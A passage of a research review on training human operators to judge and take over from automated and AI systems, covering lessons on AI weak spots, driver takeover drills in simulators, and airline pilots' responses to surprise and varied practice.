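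The algorithm also had trouble finding weak spots in a simulation where the researchers knew their locations. They created artificial people and AI systems with set strengths and weaknesses, such as an AI that was good at daytime images and bad at highways, and compared the regions the algorithm found with the real ones. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match, the algorithm scored 0.02 for road images and 0.17 for exam questions. A rule that covers only part of a weak spot can still be useful, but trainees should not assume it shows exactly where the AI fails.

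The gain on road images may have come mainly from participants learning when to trust the AI, rather than from catching more of its errors. After the lessons, participants chose the AI's answer for 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% without lessons. The published accuracy figures do not separate wrong AI answers that participants accepted from right ones that they rejected, so the result is evidence of better decisions overall, but not specifically of better error detection.

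The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and its explanations often contained statements of uncertainty, which already warned participants to be careful. In the four-zone framework, this was an AI-dominant task, where knowing the AI's weak spots helps only if the person can answer those questions better. The lessons had more room to help with the road images, because people and the AI were about equally accurate on them.

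Displaying the rules during the task was no substitute for lessons. On the exam questions, participants who saw only these recommendations scored about 5 points lower than those without them, a difference that was not significant after correction, and took 6 seconds longer per question. On the road images, adding recommendations to the lessons increased decision time from 5.9 to 7.6 seconds without improving accuracy.

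These results are from 2023, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. After a major update, an employer would have to collect new data on both the AI and its users. As a system improves, the employer also needs more cases to find the errors that remain. An employer that updates its software every month might not finish the lessons for one version before the next arrives.

### A written guide or a practice round

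A simpler approach is to give operators a description of the system or let them try it out. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared these two methods in a study of 60 university students and staff, nearly all experienced video-game players. Each participant flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft alongside a second controlled by a computer agent. They had four minutes to identify targets and weapons, and could give the agent orders. The agent followed fixed rules, so it was closer to conventional automation than to a language model.

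Twenty participants read a six-page guide to the agent's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 had a practice round with the agent, and the remaining 20 learned only how to command it. All 60 then played four rounds.

| Preparation | Average score per round | Correct answers about the agent's behaviour (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 1,275 | 1.50 |
| Guide | 1,287 | 1.85 |
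| Practice round | 1,295 | 1.84 |

Neither the scores nor the answers differed significantly between the groups. With 20 people in each group and only three questions, the experiment could have missed an improvement in understanding.

The way people used the agent did change. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the participants' own, so it made sense to send it to identify weapons, the more dangerous task. Participants who had read the guide or practised did this more often, especially in the first two rounds. The others began to do the same later, as they gained experience. Learning this a few rounds earlier might be valuable for an operator whose first mistake could be fatal, even if the average score stays the same.

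The guide also had a drawback. Many of its readers left nearly all the dangerous work to the agent, so their scores were reliable but moderate and they missed the bonus for finishing early. The guide group used the agent's automatic mode less than the other groups did, and eight of its members said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they read. Participants who had a practice round were more willing to try the automatic mode, but reported more effort and frustration.

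Bowers and colleagues found that knowing an agent's strengths and weaknesses helped people divide the work sooner. They did not make the agent fail, so the experiment did not test whether this knowledge would also help people notice the agent's mistakes and take over. They recommend combining a guide with structured practice and free experimentation, but they did not test that combination.

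## Do takeover drills make drivers take over more safely?

Drivers have less time than physicians to judge whether an automated system is wrong, and after taking over they also have to steer and brake. Researchers have therefore tested courses that teach the takeover itself, mostly in driving simulators. Simulator software follows a script, so these experiments involve conventional automation, even where a real car would rely on AI.

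### How a takeover experiment works

The driver's task depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, which includes Ford's BlueCruise, the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, a signal that asks the driver to resume control. A typical experiment has four stages:

1. The participant practises in the simulator and switches on the automation.
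2. The car drives itself for a few minutes. In Level 3 experiments, the participant usually works on a distracting task, such as arithmetic on a screen.
3. The car issues a takeover request or fails silently.
4. The participant takes over, and the simulator records what happens.

In the trials described in *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a roadworks sign appeared after two to four minutes and prompted a takeover request, and participants were expected to slow down.

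The time between the request and the point at which the car would crash or leave the conditions it was built for is the time budget. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review research on how this budget relates to drivers' takeover times and to the outcome. Researchers use several measures:

- Takeover time runs from the request until the driver disengages the automation. In a silent failure there is no request, so researchers may start the clock when the driver could first see the problem.
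- Steering quality includes how far the car strays from the centre of its lane and how abruptly it moves sideways.
- Braking quality includes how hard the driver brakes.
- Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 40 metres from a stationary truck at 20 metres per second has two seconds left.
- Crashes are the clearest outcome, but a small experiment may produce too few to compare.

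### Why a faster takeover can be a worse one

Takeover time is easy to measure, but it shows only when the automation was turned off. In some simulators, the driver turns it off with a button, so a driver could press the button before looking up and record a fast time even though nobody was steering the car.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and issues a request 180 metres before a stationary truck, which gives the driver six seconds. If she brakes as soon as she takes over, the deceleration she needs is the square of her speed divided by twice the remaining distance:

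| Takeover after | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 135 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 3.0 seconds | 90 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 4.5 seconds | 45 m | 10.0 m/s² |

A driver who spends three seconds checking the road and mirrors can still stop by braking firmly, while one who takes over after 1.5 seconds and swerves into an occupied lane causes a crash. But drivers can't wait too long, because a modern car can brake at no more than about 10 m/s² on dry asphalt. Half a second of delay matters much more near the end of the time budget than at the beginning.

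### Training for announced takeovers

Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, present a routine for Level 3 drivers called CHAT (check, assess and take over). The driver checks the surroundings and assesses the risks before resuming control. The training course used narrated slides, animations and an expert's commentary on the procedure, while a comparison group read an operating manual.

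RAC Foundation's *Introducing CHAT (CHeck, Assess and Takeover)* reports that, in the simulator, drivers trained in CHAT took 7.3 seconds to first look at the road after the car told them to prepare to drive. The manual group took 21 seconds. CHAT-trained drivers also kept glancing at their other activity for an average of 1.8 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds in the manual group. Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Driver training for future automated vehicles* describes the manual group's glancing time as almost ten times longer, but by these figures it is about six times longer.

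These are large differences in attention, but they do not show that the CHAT group drove more safely. The drivers evidently had plenty of notice, since 21 seconds would be far too late for a truck six seconds away. The manual group might have looked up sooner if the request had been urgent. The two courses differed in format as well as content, so the narrated slides may have helped as much as the three-step routine.

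A later experiment used shorter warnings and included actual drills. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, trained 48 new drivers in China, none of whom had driven more than 5,000 km in the past year. They randomly assigned 16 drivers to each of three courses:

- The baseline group received only basic information on using the automation.
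- The knowledge and attitude group also learned about the system's limits and how distraction affects a takeover. They studied crashes and the driver's legal responsibility for responding in time.
- The KAP group (knowledge, attitude and practice) had the same lessons, then learned the steps of a takeover and practised them four times in the simulator. After each attempt, they received feedback on their response time and accuracy.

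The takeover steps were to stop the other task and scan key areas around the car, then disengage the automation, then monitor traffic and choose a manoeuvre. In the test, every driver heard four spoken requests to take over, each six or ten seconds before a construction site or a bank of dense fog. Until each request, they did arithmetic at their own pace or a memory task at a set pace.

| Measure | Knowledge and attitude, compared with baseline | KAP, compared with baseline | KAP, compared with knowledge and attitude |
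|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 0.85 seconds shorter | 0.82 seconds shorter | No significant difference |
| Average distance from lane centre | No significant difference | 0.11 m smaller | No significant difference |
| Time spent looking at the road ahead before the request | 10.7 points more | 13.1 points more | No significant difference |
| Time spent looking at the other task before the request | 14.6 points less | 22.8 points less | No significant difference |
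| Rated workload during the takeover (0–20) | No significant difference | 2.4 points lower | 1.6 points lower |

At the road's speed limit of 120 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres in 0.85 seconds, so the faster response could matter. Both trained groups also drove more slowly during the takeover than the baseline group.

The evidence for better steering is weaker. The KAP drivers stayed 11 centimetres closer to the lane centre than the baseline group, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 23 centimetres. Contrary to the paper's conclusion, they did not stay significantly closer than the knowledge and attitude group. The groups did not differ significantly in how hard they braked, and the measures did not include crashes or time to collision.

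### Skill, trust or less distraction

The three groups' trust in the automation did not differ significantly (p = 0.2). Wang and colleagues infer that KAP training may work more by improving drivers' ability to carry out the steps of a takeover than by changing their trust. But with 16 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in trust.

Practised skill also cannot explain the faster takeovers, because drivers in the knowledge and attitude group were just as fast without any drills. It better explains the lower workload, which appeared only in the KAP group, which had practised. That group's heart rate also rose less during takeovers than the baseline group's, but the difference was only 0.7 beats per minute.

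The trained drivers may have responded sooner because they were less distracted before the takeover request. Both groups had spent more time looking at the road, so more of them may already have been looking at it when the request came. DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), whom Wang and colleagues cite, found that lessons on the driver's responsibility led to shorter takeover times than lessons on the system's limits. Telling drivers that they are responsible might therefore be a simple way to get a faster response.

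Watching the road more has a drawback at Level 3, where drivers are supposed to be free to do other things. The KAP group glanced at the non-driving task over a third less often than either of the other groups and completed fewer arithmetic problems. If drivers have to keep watching the road to take over safely, they lose much of the benefit of Level 3 automation. They may also go back to using their phones outside the study, when nobody is recording their eye movements.

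The kind of distraction matters too. KAP drivers scanned a wider area than either of the other groups while doing arithmetic at their own pace, but the size of this effect is uncertain because the published differences between the groups are inconsistent with one another. The groups did not differ during the memory task, which drivers could not pause. A driver in an online meeting might therefore benefit less than one answering emails, at least until the car asks for help.

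### Taking over without a request

The Ford driver in San Antonio needed to recognise a danger his car had probably not warned him about. *Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails* (Roberts and Ebadi, 2020) tested a computer course that taught drivers to recognise such dangers when using Level 2 automation. Trainees watched 14 scenes, each made up of seven snapshots from the driver's seat, and clicked a button when they would take over. Half of the scenes called for a takeover, for example because the lane markings had worn away or a cyclist was crossing.

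The course used a method called 3M, for mistake, mentoring and mastery. Trainees who missed a takeover received an explanation and tried again, with up to three attempts per scene. Trainees who clicked correctly still had to give a reason, and the program supplied the right reason if theirs was wrong. This prevented trainees from passing by clicking whenever something appeared on the road.

Roberts and Ebadi randomly assigned 36 drivers to take this course, read the relevant sections of an owner's manual, or take a placebo course on unrelated features such as parking sensors. All the drivers then went through ten simulated scenes, seven of which required them to take over. The scene descriptions don't include any takeover request from the car.

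| Preparation | Successful takeovers |
|---|---|
| Computer course | 91.7% |
| Owner's manual | 27.0% |
| Placebo course | 23.7% |

The computer course therefore had a very large effect, while the manual made little difference. Participants given the manual had read only the relevant pages and taken a quiz on them, so owners who don't read the manual would presumably do no better.

However, the drivers took the test right after the course, and the test closely resembled what they had practised. The construction zone and the oversized truck had the same written descriptions in both. Other scenes were variations, such as a cyclist riding ahead in the lane instead of crossing the road. The test also counted a takeover as correct in situations where the course had taught drivers to take over. So part of the gap may reflect drivers agreeing with the course about when to take over, rather than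 noticing danger better.

Roberts and Ebadi conclude that the course did not make drivers oversensitive, which implies that nobody in this group took over in the three scenes without hazards. Their sentence reporting this contains a double negative and literally means the opposite. Even if nobody did take over, drivers had little reason to in these scenes. A harder test would include a hazard that the car can handle by itself, because an overly suspicious driver would be most likely to intervene there.

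Another pair of experiments, reported in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025), had less encouraging results. Each trained 60 drivers. In the first, all participants watched a video on what the systems do and their limits. One group also learned about problems such as overtrust and distraction, and another received feedback on a knowledge test. The second experiment compared videos with training in a real car, and passive demonstrations with active practice.

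All the courses generally improved knowledge, but none led to significantly better decisions about switching the system off in simulated drives through conditions like fog, dark tunnels and faded lane markings. Some produced faster responses or steadier steering in particular comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern.

Both experiments compared training courses with one another, and neither had an untrained group. The results would have looked much the same if every course had helped equally, so they don't show that training has no effect on drivers' decisions.

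The first experiment also gave drivers little reason to take over. Zhang and colleagues programmed the automation to keep working in all the difficult situations so that its performance wouldn't influence drivers' decisions. A driver who watched the car handle the fog well and left the automation on would have made the wrong choice by the researchers' standard, even though nothing bad happened.

The gain in knowledge from feedback is also uncertain. Drivers in the feedback group learned the correct answers to the first test, and the test after the video repeated its questions, so they could have remembered the answers without understanding the system any better.

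### Visual scanning and mental effort

Training could improve how drivers watch the road before it improves their takeovers. Manser, Noble and colleagues (2019) looked for such effects in *Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology*, which covers two studies for Safe-D, a US university research centre. They report that the benefits were mainly in visual scanning and mental load, not in short-term driving performance, but their detailed results support this only weakly.

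The simulator study had 30 drivers aged 55 or older. Ten watched videos about a Level 2 system, ten received a demonstration from an instructor, and ten had no instruction. All 30 then followed another car while alternating between assisted and manual driving.

Untrained men spent 35.4% of the time looking at the side touchscreen, which held the system's controls, compared with 8.5% for men who had watched the videos and 13.8% for men who had seen the demonstration. But among women, the share was 2.7% without training, 10.8% after the videos and 8.1% after the demonstration. Comparisons between the training groups were not significant. The published statistics imply that this analysis included only 15 drivers, or two or three for each combination of sex and training.

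Drivers' ratings of mental effort, on a scale from 0 to 150, were also mixed. Men who had watched the videos reported more effort than untrained men (74.6 against 52.8), while women who had watched them reported less than untrained women (51.8 against 79.8). Averaging the figures for men and women gives 66.3 without training, 63.2 after the videos and 59.0 after the demonstration. Again, the differences between training groups were not statistically significant.

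A driver who is making less effort isn't necessarily safer, either. She may be finding a takeover manoeuvre easier, but on a long assisted drive she may have stopped watching closely.

The one notable difference in driving performance is also hard to interpret. On the first drive, untrained women stayed an average of 8.8 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with about three seconds for women in the two trained groups. Manser and colleagues regard the longer gap as safer, but they had asked participants to follow closely, so the untrained women may have been less comfortable with the task.

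In the second study, 40 people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on a closed track, at no more than 35 mph. This was the only one of these experiments to test drivers with a real car's automation. Half the drivers had read part of the operator's manual, and half had completed an interactive course in the parked car. The two groups did not differ in their glances away from the road.

Neither method taught the system's limits well. After training, only four of the 40 drivers could identify all the situations in which the adaptive cruise control might not work as expected, and after the drive only two could. For lane keeping, only one driver could do so after training, and only one after the drive. The questionnaire gave no credit for partly correct answers, but a driver who knows most of the limits may still get into trouble at the one she has forgotten.

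While working on another task, younger drivers (aged 18 to 25) also took longer glances away from the road when the automation was on, averaging 1.53 seconds compared with 1.09 seconds when driving manually. Both studies measured how people watch the road with the automation on, but neither required drivers to take over from a failure.

### Instruction and experience of earlier takeovers

Drivers learn from a takeover request even without training. After one request, they know what it sounds like, how the car responds when the automation switches off, and that another request may follow. Unless the comparison group has had the same experience, researchers may attribute to a course what drivers learned from the request itself.

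Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem. All 48 drivers got one takeover request in a practice drive before any training. The baseline group and the knowledge and attitude group therefore began the test having done the same number of takeovers, so extra practice cannot explain the 0.85-second difference between them.

The KAP group had four more takeovers than the others but was not significantly faster than the knowledge and attitude group. Its lower workload could come from the repetition, the explanation of the steps or the feedback, because it received all three. Adding a group that repeated four takeovers without explanation or feedback would show how much repetition contributes.

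The test itself also gave drivers practice, because each of them faced four takeover requests. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and warning times so that this practice would not distort comparisons among them. But the published results combine the four requests, so they don't show whether the baseline group caught up during the test.

In one of the AutoCAMS experiments, participants without failure-exposure training did much better at the second missed alarm than at the first. If drivers learn as quickly, an average over four takeover requests understates the benefit of training at the first request and overstates it at the fourth. Results for the first request alone would be more useful for drivers who have never had a takeover request.

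### One training session or several

The KAP group did all four drills in one session (massed practice) rather than spreading them over days or weeks (distributed practice). The refresher courses that AVSC recommends for test drivers are a form of distributed practice, although they also restore lost skills.

Manser and colleagues recommend spreading training over time, and suggest monitoring drivers continuously and giving them periodic feedback on their performance. Neither of their studies compared training schedules, so their results don't show whether spreading training out helps.

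To test it, researchers could give one group four drills in an afternoon and another group one drill a week for four weeks, with the same instructions and feedback. Both groups should take the test the same length of time after their last drill, perhaps three months. If they started together and took the test on the same date, the weekly group would have practised more recently and might do better for that reason alone.

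The better schedule may also depend on what drivers need to learn. A short reminder on the car's display might be enough to help them remember that the car does not brake for stationary vehicles. Learning to brake and change lanes under pressure takes time in a simulator or on a closed course, and four separate visits cost more to organise than one.

### From the simulator to the road

None of the experiments in the table retested drivers weeks or months later. The experiments also differ in how drivers could tell that they had to take over.

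| Experiment | What told drivers to take over | Situations that differed from the training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (KAP) | A spoken request | Not tested separately |
| Roberts and Ebadi (computer course) | Only the scene itself | New versions of the trained types |
| Zhang and colleagues, first experiment | Only the scene itself, while the automation kept working | Mostly limits covered in the course |
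| Manser and colleagues, both studies | No failures to take over from | Not applicable |

The computer course comes closest to preparing drivers for silent failures, but seven of its ten test scenes required a takeover, so participants had good reason to expect one. The KAP experiment provides no direct evidence on silent failures. Wang and colleagues suggest that better visual scanning may help drivers detect them early, but acknowledge that their scenarios could not test this.

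Zhang and colleagues found hints, which they call inconclusive, that training in a real car may help more in situations very similar to those in the course, while videos may help across a wider range of situations. If this pattern is real, a carmaker that offers only a test drive with an instructor could leave buyers unprepared for failures that did not occur on that drive.

There is reasonable evidence from simulators that training makes drivers respond sooner to a request to take over, and one small experiment suggests that it can help them recognise when to take over without a request. There is much weaker evidence that they then steer or brake more safely. A course on drivers' responsibilities may be enough to make them look up at the road, but it is unlikely to teach new drivers how to avoid a hazard such as a truck.

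None of these experiments counted the trained drivers' later crashes on real roads, so they do not show whether training affects crashes. Zhang and colleagues also write that the relationship between training and safe driving in the real world needs more research.

Private motorists, unlike professional test drivers, can also ignore a course. In focus groups for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, participants reported learning about their cars mainly by trial and error. They wanted easy-to-use training that they could take at their own pace, and they rejected the idea of a dealership demonstration. In the on-road part of the project, participants were more likely to report using interactive training than a video or a flip-book. This makes a computer course more promising than a manual, but reported use doesn't show that a course reduces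 crashes.

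## Do practised responses hold up under surprise and over time?

Most of the drivers in these experiments were tested soon after training and had reason to expect a takeover. An operator at work may see no failures for months, then face one while thinking about something else. The training helps then only if the operator has retained enough of the skill and can apply it in a situation unlike the practice.

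Aviation has the longest record on both points, because airlines have drilled pilots for decades to take over from autopilots and cope with failed equipment. The pilot experiments described here were done in simulators and involved conventional aircraft systems, not AI.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In 2013 Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a test of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. The 747 pilots dealt with emergencies in a realistic simulator, first in the form they knew from training and then in unfamiliar forms. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) lists the three emergencies as a sudden change of wind near the ground, an engine failure on take-off, and a stall, in which the wings meet the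 air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

All 18 pilots responded correctly to emergencies in familiar forms, so all of them would have passed a test that used only those forms. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

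Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills leave out practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take. Supporters of the exposure view object to predictable drills for the same reason.

However, an unfamiliar emergency may be harder as well as less expected, so a pilot might handle an unusual stall badly even with a minute's warning. Landman, Groen and colleagues also point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner and his colleagues did not report checking whether the pilots had been surprised. Their own 2017 experiment kept the emergency the same and changed what the pilots expected.

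### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Twenty airline pilots had a briefing on stall recovery and then practised recovering from eight dangerous situations in the simulator. Four of these were stalls, and the pilots repeated the last situation until they got it right. Each pilot then went through the same stall twice. The researchers caused it with an artificial tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

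The experimenters told each pilot that the expected stall would happen at a certain landmark. Before the surprise stall, they let him believe that the stall exercises were over and that a study of sensory illusions had begun. They asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale low in the cockpit, and started the stall while he was looking at it. Half of the pilots had the expected stall first.

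The researchers checked four parts of the recovery procedure:

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it, expected stall | Pilots who did it, surprising stall | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
| Push down far enough and long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
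| Use the trim to help push down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

Cohen's d expresses a difference in units of the normal spread between people, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Together, the pilots met 46 of 80 criteria when they expected the stall and 20 when they did not. No pilot met more criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall. The largest drop was in pushing the nose down first, which restores the wings' lift.

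The pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 out of 10 for the expected stall and 8.4 for the unexpected one. Their anxiety did not differ significantly between the two, so fear probably doesn't explain the errors. Landman and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to surprise, a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. Surprised pilots have to work out what is happening before they can remember the right procedure.

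Startle, unlike surprise, is a physical reflex to a sudden and intense stimulus such as a bang. Diarra and colleagues report that it can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. The unexpected stall also startled the pilots more, though only moderately, so the experiment doesn't completely separate startle from surprise.

It also does not separate surprise from distraction. The pilots took about two seconds longer to respond to the unexpected stall, but they had been looking away from their instruments when it began. Looking away explains the delay better than it explains why pilots then left out steps or did them in the wrong order.

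All the pilots recovered, and they lost an average of only 186 feet more altitude in the surprise stall than in the expected one. They had also practised only briefly. Even when they expected the stall, about half of them failed to meet three of the four criteria, and Landman and colleagues accept that fully proficient pilots might withstand surprise. Casner's results make this less likely, because his pilots had practised the emergencies he tested in their regular training and still struggled.

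### Predictable and varied practice

In 2018 the same research group tested a remedy. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type most of them had little experience with. Ten had predictable practice and ten had varied practice. The researchers assigned them mostly at random, but moved a few pilots to balance experience between the groups.

Everybody flew 14 short exercises, about half an hour in total. Six were take-offs with an engine failure, four were low passes over a runway with a rudder fault, and four were low passes with an engine failure. The predictable group did all the exercises of one kind before moving on to the next, with many exact repetitions. Before each exercise, the pilots learned what would fail and how to respond.

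The varied group switched between kinds of exercise after every two runs. Before the first run of each pair, the researchers said only that something would go wrong, and they explained the fault afterwards. They also varied the wind, when the failure happened and, for engine failures, which side it was on.

The surprise test took place at a different airport. The right engine gradually lost most of its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. When one engine is weak, the stronger one turns and rolls the aircraft towards the weak side. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons (the flaps on the wings that control roll), but only while air flows over them fast enough. Below about 80 knots they cannot counter full power on one side, and adding power strengthens the turn and roll. A pilot therefore had to land fast, or come down steeply with little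 power. Neither group had practised such a landing.

| Result in the surprise test | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Power on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Share of the final phase spent correcting with uneven throttle | 18% | 46% |
| How easy the problem was to understand (1–5) | 3.1 | 4.0 |

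The difference in successful landings is 70 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 27 to 87 points. Effect sizes calculated from the published averages are about 1.3 for engine power, 1.0 for uneven throttle and 1.3 for understanding. Three pilots in the predictable group added power as they were losing control, which makes the roll worse.

Two control tests checked whether the varied group simply had better pilots. In one, the researchers told pilots about a rudder fault and had them land with it in a crosswind, once before the practice and once after. The groups handled the controls similarly both times. In the other, the airspeed display began to read too low after take-off, a surprise unrelated to the practice. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify this fault and the predictable group took 136 seconds, which was not a significant difference.

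These results make it less likely that the varied group was better from the start or had just got used to surprises. But only nine pilots per group provided usable times for the airspeed fault, and the 18-second difference has a margin of error of about 33 seconds either way, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

### Whether the pilots learned to diagnose

According to the researchers, varied practice makes pilots diagnose failures. Pilots who have not been told what will fail have to read the instruments, form an idea of what is wrong and choose a response. In doing so, they learn how power, speed and control affect each other, and they can apply this to a landing they have never practised.

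The results from the practice session fit this explanation. The varied group took longer to identify the rudder faults, and at first the engine failures during low passes, as one would expect of people who had to work them out. An instructor who judged the two courses by how quickly trainees identified faults in practice would therefore have picked the worse course.

*A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions* (Gillen, 2016) used a flight simulator to test training for unexpected situations. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, identifying the problem was the most important factor in a crew's success in the study's high-altitude scenario.

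But in the 2018 surprise test, the varied group was not significantly faster at naming the faults. Only five of its pilots correctly named the rudder fault, compared with seven in the predictable group. The varied group may have been too busy flying to say anything, or they may have acquired a feel for the controls without getting better at diagnosis.

The two groups had also practised different things. In the surprise test, the right engine failed. The varied group had flown on with the right engine out four times in practice, but the predictable group had met that failure only in take-offs it had to abort. Part of the benefit may therefore come from practice that was more like the test. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same set of faults and tell only one of them what was coming.

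### Stall drills with and without the build-up

A later experiment suggests that the format of a drill doesn't always matter so much. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues compared two ways of practising stall recovery with 40 airline pilots.

Twenty pilots flew the aircraft into a stall themselves, ignoring warnings until they were supposed to recover. Some training experts feared this would teach pilots to react late to real warnings. The other 20 began with a paused simulation and had to respond as soon as it started running, much as an operator must when a system suddenly hands over control. Both groups then faced an unexpected stall.

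Most measures did not differ significantly between the two groups. The pilots who had flown past the warnings reacted after 2.36 seconds and the others after 2.49. The margin of error on this difference is about a third of a second, so a large difference in reaction time is unlikely. The groups also made a similar number of corrections and reported similar levels of stress.

There were two exceptions. After training, the pilots who had flown past the warnings pushed the nose down less forcefully than in their earlier test and reported more time pressure. The force the other pilots used did not change significantly. In a separate test, the pilots who had flown past the warnings seemed somewhat better at telling stalls from other situations, but the difference was not quite significant. Landman and colleagues call the study explorative because they examined many measures without correcting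 for the number of comparisons.

Both groups knew what each exercise would contain, so the experiment did not compare predictable practice with varied practice and does not contradict the 2018 result. It does suggest that practising a sudden handover that trainees know is coming may prepare them no better for a surprise than practising with a problem they can watch develop.

In *Negative transfer of training*, a longer account of the experiment, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022) report that both groups improved on nearly all measures between tests before and after the training. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking the test a second time.

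### Too much variety in a computer game

Varied practice can also have drawbacks. In *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability in the training of procedures*, Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022) tested paid volunteers, not pilots, in an online game that did not involve taking over from automation. The players steered a spacecraft, shot at a fortress and cleared mines. A letter on the screen showed the type of mine, and each type required its own sequence of key presses.

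All players practised three sequences for the same total time. The low-variety group practised one sequence per session, the high-variety group mixed all three from the start, and a third group began with single sequences and mixed them later. The analysis covered 70 players, who took a test immediately after training and again a week later.

When the test mixed the three familiar mines, the low-variety group made more errors at the first step than the other two groups. These players had practised carrying out each sequence but had rarely needed to choose between them. This agrees with the pilot experiments, in which people who always knew what would happen did badly when they had to find out themselves.

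On a new type of mine, however, the high-variety group made more errors than the low-variety group. The mine began like a familiar one, but the player had to skip the second step. Landman and colleagues suggest that the high-variety group had concentrated on choosing the right sequence and had learned less about how the signals on the screen related to each step.

The researchers also mention a simpler explanation. They had included a decoy mine that required only the last key press, to make sure that players looked at the letter. The low-variety group had practised the decoy in the same sessions as the mine that the new mine resembled, so these players had in effect rehearsed both halves of the solution together. The harm was also limited, since the groups took about the same time to clear the new mine and nearly all players cleared it every time.

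The researchers recommend repetition early in training and more variety later. This is sensible for a procedure that trainees have not yet mastered, but the experiment offers little direct support for it, because the group that moved from repetition to variety did not clearly outperform both other groups on any test.

### How long the skills last

A week after the game, the differences between the groups had disappeared. This could mean that the format of practice matters only briefly. But everybody had taken the first test by then, and it included both repetition and variety, so it may have given each group the practice it lacked.

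Overall performance held up well over the week, but the researchers reminded the players of the key sequences before each test. The second test therefore shows that people could still carry out the sequences after a reminder, but not whether they could remember them without one. An operator whose system fails without warning gets no reminder. The 2018 pilot experiment did not test retention, because its surprise test came shortly after the practice.

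Casner and three colleagues studied a longer period of disuse in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

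Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This is a correlation, and the study did not follow pilots after a training course, so it doesn't show how fast the skills fade. It does suggest that noticing and diagnosing faults need more frequent practice than handling the controls. A refresher in which the instructor announces the fault would mostly give pilots practice in handling the controls, which is the skill that lasts best.

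Real events can serve as refreshers too. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 11 of 13 pilots said training helped them recognise when their senses were misleading them in flight. Their formal training on this came years apart, but they typically experienced disorientation in flight every few days to months. An operator whose AI system seldom fails visibly doesn't get this reinforcement, so depends more on drills.

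None of this evidence establishes how often to repeat a drill. An employer could work out its own interval by placing unannounced faults in operators' work at different times after training and recording the share they catch. Suppose operators catch 90% immediately after a course and 80% three months later. If the share keeps falling at the same proportional rate, it will be 0.9 × (0.8/0.9)^(t/3) after t months and will reach 75% after about four and a half months. An employer that wanted to stay above 75% would repeat the drill every four months.

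The employer should test different operators at each date, because taking a test is also practice, as the mine-clearing game illustrates. It would also need to test on more than two dates, since skills may fade quickly at first and more slowly later.

### AI systems that change with each update

Surprise probably affects operators of AI systems too, because its effect depends more on the person than on the system. A remote agent who has practised a response may still forget a step if the problem appears while she is dealing with another car. Announced drills are therefore likely to overstate how well operators will cope, as they did for Casner's pilots.

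Vehicle-control skills should also still apply after a software update. A test driver brakes and steers the same way whichever version of the software has failed, as long as the update does not change the controls.

Practice in diagnosis may become more important as systems change. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that checklists of the form "if this happens, do that" cannot cover the growing number of states an advanced aircraft can be in. They extend the argument to everyone who works with increasingly autonomous systems. The argument is plausible, but it does not show that people can learn diagnosis as a general skill.

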